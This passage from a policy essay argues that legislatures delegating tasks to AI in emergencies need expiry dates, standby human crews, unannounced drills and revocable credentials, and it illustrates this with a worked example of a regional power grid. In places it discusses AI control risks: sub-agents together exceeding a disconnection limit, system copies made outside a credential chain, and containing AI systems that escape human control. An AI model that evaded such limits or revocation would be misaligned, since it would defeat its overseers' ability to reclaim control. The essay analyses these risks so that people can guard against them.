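Hospitals practise for "downtime", when their electronic records are unavailable and staff have to use paper. US federal safety guidance recommends an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year.

Reports from real outages suggest that the paper procedures often fail. For *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2018), Ethan Larsen and colleagues searched about 80,000 reports of patient safety events and found 76 that described an event during downtime. In 46% of these, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or the hospital had none, and 28% indicated that staff had carried them out successfully. Staff file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures exaggerate how often the procedures fail. The study did not compare hospitals that drilled with hospitals that didn't.

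A few hours of working on paper is also poor preparation for a long outage. In October 2020 a cyberattack left the University of Vermont Medical Center without electronic records for nearly a month, and the hospital estimated its losses at more than $50 million. During a short drill, staff can postpone laboratory orders and type up their notes the next morning, but in a month-long outage this backlog becomes most of their work. A ministry could test for this by running one drill a year for several days instead of one shift.

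The claim that downtime drills help patients in real outages is therefore an assumption. It is plausible, because staff who have never seen the paper forms will presumably use them badly, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for practising manual flying.

### Restarting a power grid

After a complete blackout, grid operators have to start a few power stations without outside electricity and use them to restart the others. North American reliability standards require each regional coordinator to hold two restoration "drills, exercises, or simulations" a year, and require operators to test, at least once every three years, the power stations that would start first. Operators don't black out a region for practice, so they rehearse on simulators and test the equipment separately.

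Testing parts separately can miss faults in how they work together. When a storm blacked out South Australia in September 2016, neither of the two power stations contracted to restart the grid did so as planned, although both had to pass regular tests. The national market operator traced one failure to a switching sequence that differed from the one used in testing. Operators rebuilt the grid mainly through the power line from neighbouring Victoria, and most customers had electricity again by midnight.

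This case offers some support for training people, since the operators improvised successfully when the equipment failed. But nobody can tell how much of that success came from the drills rather than from ordinary experience or having a neighbour with power. Operators, like hospitals, assume that drills help. A 2018 review by US regulators gives evidence that fuller tests find more faults. Utilities that started one power station and then used it to energise the next learned things that led them to correct their restoration plans.

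### Deliberate faults in software services

Software companies have the most direct evidence, because they can deliberately cause the failures they fear. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live service during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A larger exercise, Chaos Kong, simulates the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud, on which Netflix runs. In September 2015, a real fault disrupted one of those regions for several hours. Netflix reported only a brief disruption to its service and credited the exercises.

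In October 2021 Facebook engineers issued a command to check the capacity of the company's internal network. It disconnected all of Facebook's data centres, causing an outage of about six hours. The company said afterwards that its regular "storm" drills, in which it takes a service or a region offline, had helped engineers bring everything back without overloading it. But it had never drilled for the loss of the whole network.

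Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither has a comparison group. They are still better evidence than any from the hospital and grid fields, because the real failure closely resembled the drill in Netflix's case and partly resembled it in Facebook's. The main reason for caution is that these drills mostly test whether software hands over to other software, and the engineers restore the system without anyone doing its job by hand.

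### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An organisation can also learn from an unplanned reversion. Under US Medicare rules, a hospital that activates its emergency plan in a real emergency can skip its next required full-scale exercise. This exemption makes sense only if someone measures how the hospital coped.

The closest thing to an unplanned drill for users of advanced AI came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, while the public received Claude Fable 5, which passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). Three days later, a Commerce Department export-control order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to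 its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The episode showed that the company could shut down a model worldwide within hours, but not for only the people the order covered. A planned test of a narrower shutdown would have revealed this limitation beforehand. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

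Most of the evidence suggests that users switched to another AI system during the suspension. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), which uses the suspension as a natural experiment, reports that many Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed available throughout. The move was easy because Fable 5 already had a built-in route to a weaker model for requests it would not handle.

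The study compares how often Fable 5 users merged code with how often developers who used Opus 4.8 all along did. If the overall conclusion in its title is right, losing the stronger model made little difference to these developers. But the comparison is between two AI models, so it can't show what would have happened if the developers had gone back to writing code themselves. The researchers also identify the model from a label that Anthropic's coding tool adds to each contribution, and code written without the tool has no such label.

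There is much less evidence that anyone returned the work to people. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) warned clients that processes dependent on the most advanced capabilities "may 'fail back' to humans", but this was advice about what to expect, not a report of what happened. NDTV reported widespread disruption to businesses, though the executive it quotes was mostly making a general point about relying on a single supplier. *Total Recall*, from the consultancy Forrester, described a substantial effect on companies as unlikely because most had not yet built the models into their products.

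The cyber-defenders who used Mythos 5 are the most likely exception, since no model with the same capabilities remained. More than 100 security experts demanded that the government reverse the order (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). On 26 June the government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5, while others waited longer. These defenders may have gone back to analysing software by hand, switched to weaker models or postponed the work. Counting how many did each would be more informative about reversion than the whole coding study.

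The suspension was a very easy test in any case. At the 5% monthly loss assumed earlier, users would lose about 0.5% of their capacity in three days of using a new model. They could also still use every other model. A ministry that lost access to all AI systems at once, after software had assigned its beds for a year, would have faced a much harder test.

Much of the advice that followed would not prepare anyone for that. Forrester recommends testing fallback models in advance. A law-firm article on Mondaq suggests options that include switching to another AI provider, older technology and manual workarounds. Switching providers protects a company against losing one supplier, but if a legislature wanted to end an emergency delegation, switching would leave the task with an AI system.

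### What Montana nearly required

The US state of Montana almost required operators of critical infrastructure to keep the ability to return to human control. The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), Senate Bill 212, covered power plants, water systems and other critical infrastructure that an AI system controlled "in whole or in part". The organisation using the AI system would have had to be able to disable the system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have needed a policy that included a fallback for continuing operations without the AI system, and would have had to review that policy annually and test it.

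This came close to requiring both standby capacity and drills, but the bill did not define a reasonable time. It also required operators to test a policy, which a company could have claimed to do by discussing it in a meeting, without asking staff to run anything.

Lawmakers removed the requirement before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The version the Montana Legislature enacted requires the operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The operator can write this policy after deploying the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The duty now applies only to AI systems that make or substantially contribute to consequential decisions,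 and the Act does not define "consequential".

The amendment may also make it harder for officials to require reversion later. The Act allows the state to restrict private use of computing only when this serves a compelling government interest. The original bill's examples of such interests included ensuring that operators could shut down AI control of infrastructure and return control to people. The enacted law instead lists ensuring that operators develop a risk management policy. The list is open-ended, so a state agency or a county could still argue that reversion drills qualify, but the original wording would have been its clearest legal support. A future legislature could amend the Act.

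### Official guidance on manual operation

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, as in dams, water treatment plants and traffic systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) contains advice on using AI in such systems. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries.

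The agencies take the loss of manual skills seriously. They warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the skills they need when the AI fails, and they advise operators to:

- build in mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control;
- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant goes back to its non-AI systems;
- add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system to their existing safety and incident procedures;
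- train staff to check the AI system's output against other evidence, including readings from separate sensors and their own senses.

They also suggest contracts that let the operator, not the supplier, decide when to disable AI features. They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

These recommendations cover most of what a plant needs to return to manual control, except practice. The agencies advise extensive testing of the AI system before and after deployment, but they don't tell operators to have staff run the plant without it at set intervals. They come closest when they observe that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training, "which is critical in an emergency". The guidance is also voluntary, and even an operator that followed it closely, with a working switch back to manual control and a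 written procedure, could discover during a real failure that nobody on the night shift had ever used either.

### How drills fail

The most common threat to these drills is probably cancellation. In 2020 the FAA let airlines postpone some recurrent pilot training because of the pandemic, which was reasonable when simulators were hard to reach and few aircraft were flying. An emergency delegation begins during a crisis, so the ministry will always have a similar reason to postpone drills in the early months. By the time it is less busy, the staff may be so out of practice that a drill looks unsafe.

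Postponing a test can be worse than cancelling it. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators planned to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the reactor's cooling pumps. A grid controller asked them to delay for about nine hours, and the test fell to the night shift. The reactor's design and the operators' breaches of procedure made the explosion possible, but the delay meant that the crew at the controls had not prepared for the test. A law that requires drills should therefore let the ministry postpone a drill only once, to a fixed date with the same staff, and count any further delay as a failed drill, so that legislators see the failure when they vote on renewal.

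A ministry can also hold its drills on easy days. If the clinicians can decide 410 requests a day, they will pass a drill on a Tuesday in June with 250 urgent patients and fail one on a Monday in January with 450. Drawing the dates by lot would prevent this, as would having an outside body pick them, provided that the ministry can't see them in advance and move staff to match.

Other drills meet the legal requirement without showing that people can do the task. If the law counts only the number of drills, the ministry can raise that number most cheaply with tabletop exercises. Staff may also keep the software open on a second screen, particularly if they worry about making a mistake. Suspending the software's credentials for the day would prevent this and also test the shutdown. The legislature should set the pass mark before the first drill, because a ministry that sees the results first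 could choose a standard it has already met.

Finally, a drill can hurt people. In March 1967 a Delta Air Lines jet crashed near New Orleans while its crew was practising a landing with two of its four engines at idle. The crash killed all six people on board and 13 on the ground. Airlines have since moved most of this training to simulators, and hospitals have a similar reason to begin with parallel decisions and partial drills.

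Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on how likely a real reversion is. Suppose a one-day drill causes two extra wrong placements per hundred among 300 urgent patients, or six in all. Monthly drills would then cause 72 a year. Suppose also that, in the first 30 days after a real reversion, clinicians would make ten extra errors per hundred patients without practice and four with it. Across 9,000 patients, the drills would prevent 540 errors. If their only benefit were preparing for a software failure, the drills would be worth the harm when the chance of a real reversion that year was above about 13%.

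In an emergency delegation, however, the handback is supposed to happen, so the chance should be close to 100%. A ministry that argues drills are too dangerous to be worthwhile is therefore implying that it doesn't expect to give the task back. It could reasonably dispute the other assumption, that practice would reduce the extra errors from ten per hundred to four, because the hospital studies have not established any such effect. The ministry could test this by drilling some hospitals more than others and comparing how they perform when the software's permission ends.

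Someone on the wards also needs the authority to stop a drill at any moment without asking the ministry. The clinicians should record a stopped drill as a result, noting when and why it was stopped. If they had to switch the software back on after 40 minutes because patients were in danger, the legislature learns that the ministry cannot yet take the task back while there is still time to train more people.

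## Combining the four safeguards: a worked example

A failed drill is useful only if legislators learn of it before they vote, and their vote matters only if somebody can take the task back. The hospital example mostly tested the safeguards one at a time. A power grid is a harsher test of all four together, because a bad handback could black out a region within minutes.

Suppose attackers have been inside a regional grid operator's computer systems for weeks, falsifying readings and opening circuit breakers faster than the dispatchers can respond. The regional assembly lets the operator's AI system reroute power and cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. The operator is the power-holder. The region uses 3,000 megawatts (MW). This figure and those that follow are illustrative.

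### The terms of the delegation

The assembly approves the following terms:

- Scope: the system may reroute power and disconnect up to 150 MW (5% of demand) at a time. It may not disconnect hospitals or waterworks, or change its own limits.
- Length: three months, or less if the supplier replaces the underlying model.
- Renewal: a separate recorded vote, needing a simple majority at month 3 and 60% at months 6 and 9. Nobody can renew the authority beyond month 12.
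- Standby crew: 30 dispatchers who can reach the control room within a day and use conventional software. The operator cannot cut their budget.
- Drills: one day every quarter, shortly before the vote, on a date that the terminating body picks.
- Terminating body: a three-member commission that the assembly appoints. It ends the authority once the national cybersecurity agency has found no attacker in the operator's network for 60 days, using the agency's own sensors.
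- Service accepted on reversion: dispatchers may disconnect up to 90 MW (3% of demand) at a time, for at most two hours per customer. This reduced service lasts no more than 60 days.
- Staged handback: when the authority ends, the crew takes over a third of the region every ten days. An outside office cancels the system's last credentials on day 30.

The scope is the most debatable term. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, accept full automation for balancing a grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow. For cyber-warfare and large failures, they want people in command, setting the AI's goals and limits. The terms roughly match this, since the assembly sets the limits and the system chooses actions within them. But CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of physical equipment when no person is in the loop, so only the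 attack justifies this much autonomy.

The 150 MW limit has to cover the system and all its sub-agents together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Each buys one item, which is within its own limit, so together they buy two. Two sub-agents on the grid could likewise disconnect 300 MW without either exceeding its own limit.

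### Published proposals for revocable authority

Several published proposals would put similar limits on AI authority, though most are designed for ordinary business software, not emergencies. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, covers agents that pass tasks to each other and to people. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) covers agents in live use, and *Delegation Rights* (2026) covers agents that act inside a person's online accounts. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates for high-risk systems. For comparison, Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* describes a US bill from the 2023–24 Congress on presidential emergencies.

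| Proposal | What ends the authority | How it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues, for high-stakes tasks | The task finishes, or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour | New permission for the next task, with human or outside approval where appropriate |
| *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* | A time limit on every permission | A controller grants it again at intervals and logs each renewal |
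| *Delegation Rights* | The account holder withdraws it | The account holder goes on authorising it |
| *AI Deployment Authorisation* | A serious incident, faulty evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, or new regulatory thresholds | It continues until one of these happens |
| Protect Democracy, on the US bill | 30 days pass | A majority of both houses votes for it |

The certificates have the weakest time limit because all the listed grounds for withdrawing them are events, so a system that never triggers one could keep its authority indefinitely. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws on aviation certification to propose a combination: a list of events that end an approval, a maximum interval between checks, and a named person who has to start each new check. The grid terms also combine a date with an event (the replacement of the model), but they should name someone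 at the operator who must report the replacement.

The US bill gives legislators a much earlier check than the grid terms do. But monthly votes would happen more often than the quarterly drills, and legislators who vote that often could easily start approving without thinking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns of a similar problem in software, where excessive requests lead users to grant blanket permission.

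The engineering proposals are more precise about software acting on the system's behalf. In the five-plane design, an agent can pass on a permission but cannot extend it, so if the grid system's credential expires in five days, any credential it gives a sub-agent must expire by then too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one credential also cancel every credential derived from it. A copy of the system created outside this chain of credentials would have no valid credential, so other systems that check credentials would refuse its requests.

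After the AI's credentials are cancelled, the grid still needs dispatchers who can run it. Tomašev and colleagues tentatively suggest giving people some tasks that the AI could have done, to preserve their skills. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, calls for a register of delegated work and for teams to be able to return any of it to people "without friction or stigma". TechRound reports a British amendment that would let ministers switch off AI systems in an emergency. A minister who switched off the grid's AI would also need people ready to run the grid.

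### Three versions of the same year

The earlier capacity model, with its 60% threshold and 5% monthly loss, can show what the terms achieve. The only new assumption is that each quarterly drill restores half of the capacity the crew has lost. For example, capacity has fallen 14 points to 86% by month 3, and the drill restores 7 points.

Eventually each drill restores as much capacity as was lost since the previous one. If capacity is x just after a drill, it falls to 0.857x three months later, and the next drill closes half the remaining gap to 100%. Solving x = (1 + 0.857x)/2 gives a capacity of about 88% after each drill and 75% before the next one.

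| Month | Capacity without drills | Capacity with quarterly drills | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | |
| 3 | 86% | 86%, then 93% | First renewal vote |
| 4 | 81% | 88% | |
| 5 | 77% | 84% | The agency removes the attackers |
| 6 | 74% | 80%, then 90% | Second vote |
| 7 | 70% | 85% | 60 days without an attacker |
| 8 | 66% | 81% | |
| 9 | 63% | 77%, then 89% | Third vote |
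| 10 | 60% (just under) | 84% | |
| 11 | 57% | 80% | |
| 12 | 54% | 76%, then 88% | Authority due to end for good |

In the first version, the assembly passes only the expiry clause. The operator moves its dispatchers to other jobs, so the second column shows the capacity they could provide if they all came back, which would take about two months. The assembly renews at month 3 because the attack is still going on. At month 6 the operator reports that its software still blocks suspicious commands every day, and the assembly can't tell whether these are attacks or false alarms. Refusing to renew would leave the control room almost empty, so the assembly renews then and again at month 9. At month 12 even recalling every dispatcher would provide only 54% of the old capacity, and the assembly has to change the law to let the system continue.

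The second version adds the standby crew. Its members leave and forget at the same rate, but they can start within a day, so the assembly could refuse renewal at months 3, 6 and 9. But the assembly doesn't know this, because nobody has tested the crew. If, as assumed earlier, something has a 5% chance of disabling the fallback each month, the chance that it no longer works is 26% by month 6 and 46% by month 12. An honest operator would have to tell the assembly that it cannot promise the power will stay on. A cautious assembly renews until the crew falls below the line in month 10. A distrustful one, like the American legislatures that let powers lapse, might refuse at month 6, and the dispatchers would probably cope.

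In the third version, with all four safeguards, the first drill reveals that the crew's logins have expired, and the operator fixes them. The second drill goes well. The assembly still renews the delegation at month 6, because the attackers have been gone for only a month. At month 7 the commission declares the emergency over without waiting for the next vote, when the crew still has 85% of its original capacity. The staged handback takes 30 days, and people are running the grid again by month 8.

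### When drills are skipped

This result depends on the operator holding the drills. If it skips the month 6 drill, capacity falls to 68% by month 9, which is still enough. If it also skips the month 9 drill, capacity drops below 60% during month 12. Once the drills have settled into their long-run pattern, the crew can go about seven months without one, so the operator can skip one drill but not two in a row.

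No study supports the assumption that a drill restores half the loss, but the crew stays above the line if each drill restores at least a quarter of it. The conclusion depends more on how fast capacity falls. If capacity fell by 10% a month, it would settle at about 57% before each drill, so the crew would have to practise more often.

Drills also cannot replace dispatchers who leave. Even if each drill fully restored the remaining dispatchers' skills, losing 3% of staff a month would reduce capacity to below 60% by month 15. The crew's budget therefore has to pay for recruits, who need enough training to take part in the drills.

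### How the safeguards depend on each other

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that someone who reviews an AI system's actions needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Legislators voting on renewal need the same things. In the first version of the year, the delegation has an expiry date but people lack the capacity to take over, so legislators have to renew it. In the second, they could refuse but lack the information to do so safely. A drill just before the vote shows them how much load the crew would have to disconnect and what the crew could not do.

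A day-long drill without the AI system also gives the commission some evidence of whether the attackers have gone or the system is holding them off. Patient attackers might do nothing that day, so the commission also needs the cybersecurity agency's sensors, which don't depend on the AI system's count of blocked commands.

The commission in turn protects the drills by choosing their dates and telling the assembly when the operator skips one. The commission can declare the emergency over without a crew, but doing so would either cause a blackout or, more likely, lead the assembly to override the declaration.

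Staged expiry avoids a sudden gap. If the crew makes a serious mistake in the first ten days, it affects a third of the region while the AI system still runs the rest. The system's permission has to shrink at each stage, so that it cannot act in areas that have gone back to people. The fixed last day is equally important, because an open-ended handback would become another carry-over clause.

The assembly could also reduce the authority in stages before it expires. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that delegated authority should narrow as the evidence behind it gets thinner. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, applied a similar principle in software whose permissions contract and recover as evidence changes, and tested it on simulated trading. On the grid, a failed drill or late data could cut the limit from 150 MW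 to 75 MW until the operator fixed the problem. The assembly might be more willing to use this penalty than to end the delegation.

### The cost

Suppose each of the 30 dispatchers costs €100,000 a year, each drill requires €250,000 of extra reserve power, and the commission costs €1 million a year. The total is €5 million a year, or €2.50 for each of two million customers. A 12-hour blackout of the whole region would leave 36,000 megawatt-hours of demand unmet. If each lost megawatt-hour costs the economy €10,000, the blackout would cost €360 million. The safeguards would pay for themselves if they reduced the annual chance of such a blackout by about 1.4 percentage points, before counting the value of being able to end the delegation.

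The objection is stronger for an organisation that has delegated many tasks, since ten tasks that need different skills may need ten crews. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents keep standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work that people can easily undo, and reserve strict controls for settings such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. An operator following this approach would pay for crews only where losing the service would be serious. If it can't afford a crew for such a task, it should delegate less of that task.

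### Reverting while the threat persists

Attackers could hide in the operator's network until the AI system is switched off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that have escaped human control, which is that officials who relax containment before removing the threat return to where they started. The commission's test is therefore whether the agency has found attackers in the network, and a quiet month on the grid is not enough.

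But a commission that insisted on certainty would never finish. Gruetzemacher notes that the only sure way to neutralise a rogue system is to leave some or all containment in place indefinitely, and he doubts anyone would accept this without a near-existential disaster. The 60-day rule will sometimes end the delegation too early. The assembly could limit the damage by letting the commission restore the system's authority once, for up to 14 days, if the agency finds the attackers again. Restoring it for longer would need a new vote.

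Gruetzemacher also recommends that automatic safety cut-offs default to disconnection if they are compromised. For the grid's AI system, this is safe only while the crew can take over. By month 12 of the first two versions, disconnecting the system would cause the blackout that the delegation was meant to prevent.

### Rivals who keep their AI running

This objection hardly applies to a regional grid, which usually has no competitor, but it is serious for armies and AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues think the pressure from Amdahl's law, described earlier, is strongest when companies compete for an early lead that could become permanent. A company that returned decisions to people on schedule could fall behind one that didn't.

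Some safeguards hurt a company's competitiveness more than others. Four drill days a year take up about 1% of the system's time, and a standby crew does not slow it down at all. Only ending the delegation gives up the system's speed. A company under competitive pressure could therefore keep its ability to take the task back, even if it was not yet willing to do so.

Rules that bind every competitor would reduce the pressure further. Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors", mandatory checks that nobody can skip to save time or money. Pistillo and colleagues want US companies to use a common standard to report how much they have delegated to AI, which would help regulators see who was falling short. Neither proposal would bind a foreign rival. The objection still largely holds between hostile states, and a government that expects to face this pressure should be especially careful about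 what it delegates in the first place.

### When the AI system does the job better

Suppose the grid has been more reliable under the AI system than it ever was under people. Before the assembly extends the delegation past its end date on the strength of that record, it should compare the software with a practised crew using good conventional tools. Without drills, the only dispatchers available for comparison will not have practised for a year. If practised dispatchers make four errors per hundred decisions, unpractised ones make eight and the software makes three, the software appears to prevent five errors per hundred decisions, but four of those result from the dispatchers' loss of practice during the delegation.

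A better average can also hide losses. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, simulated a supply chain run by AI agents with varying degrees of autonomy. Overall, autonomy was only weakly linked to each firm's costs, but more autonomy helped firms near the source of supply and harmed those nearer the customer. On the grid, average time without power might fall from 60 minutes a year to 40 while the 5% of customers in remote valleys go from 60 minutes to 200. The assembly might accept that trade-off, but it should know about it.

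After twelve months, the assembly can no longer renew the delegation by emergency vote. If the software still looks better, the assembly can keep it by passing an ordinary law that makes the delegation permanent. Otherwise, the authority ends. Supporters of the law cannot rely on the emergency and have to argue openly that the AI system should run the grid in normal times. Opponents can propose changes to the terms, which British MPs could not do with their terrorism orders.

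Administrative law, which governs public agencies, offers a model for such a statute. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that legislatures already delegate to agencies that know more than legislators do and may drift from the goals they were given. Administrative law sets rules for when legislatures may delegate, what they may delegate, and which procedures keep agencies to their purpose. A permanent law for the grid could likewise define the system's task, require published standards for judging it, and let customers challenge its decisions.

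The same law should specify whether the standby crew stays. The assembly can make the AI's authority permanent and still keep the ability to reclaim it, and a crew that costs €3 million a year may be worth keeping even if people never run the grid again. If the assembly decides to disband the crew, it should vote on that separately, because a later assembly could repeal the rest of the law in a day but would need months or years to train new dispatchers.
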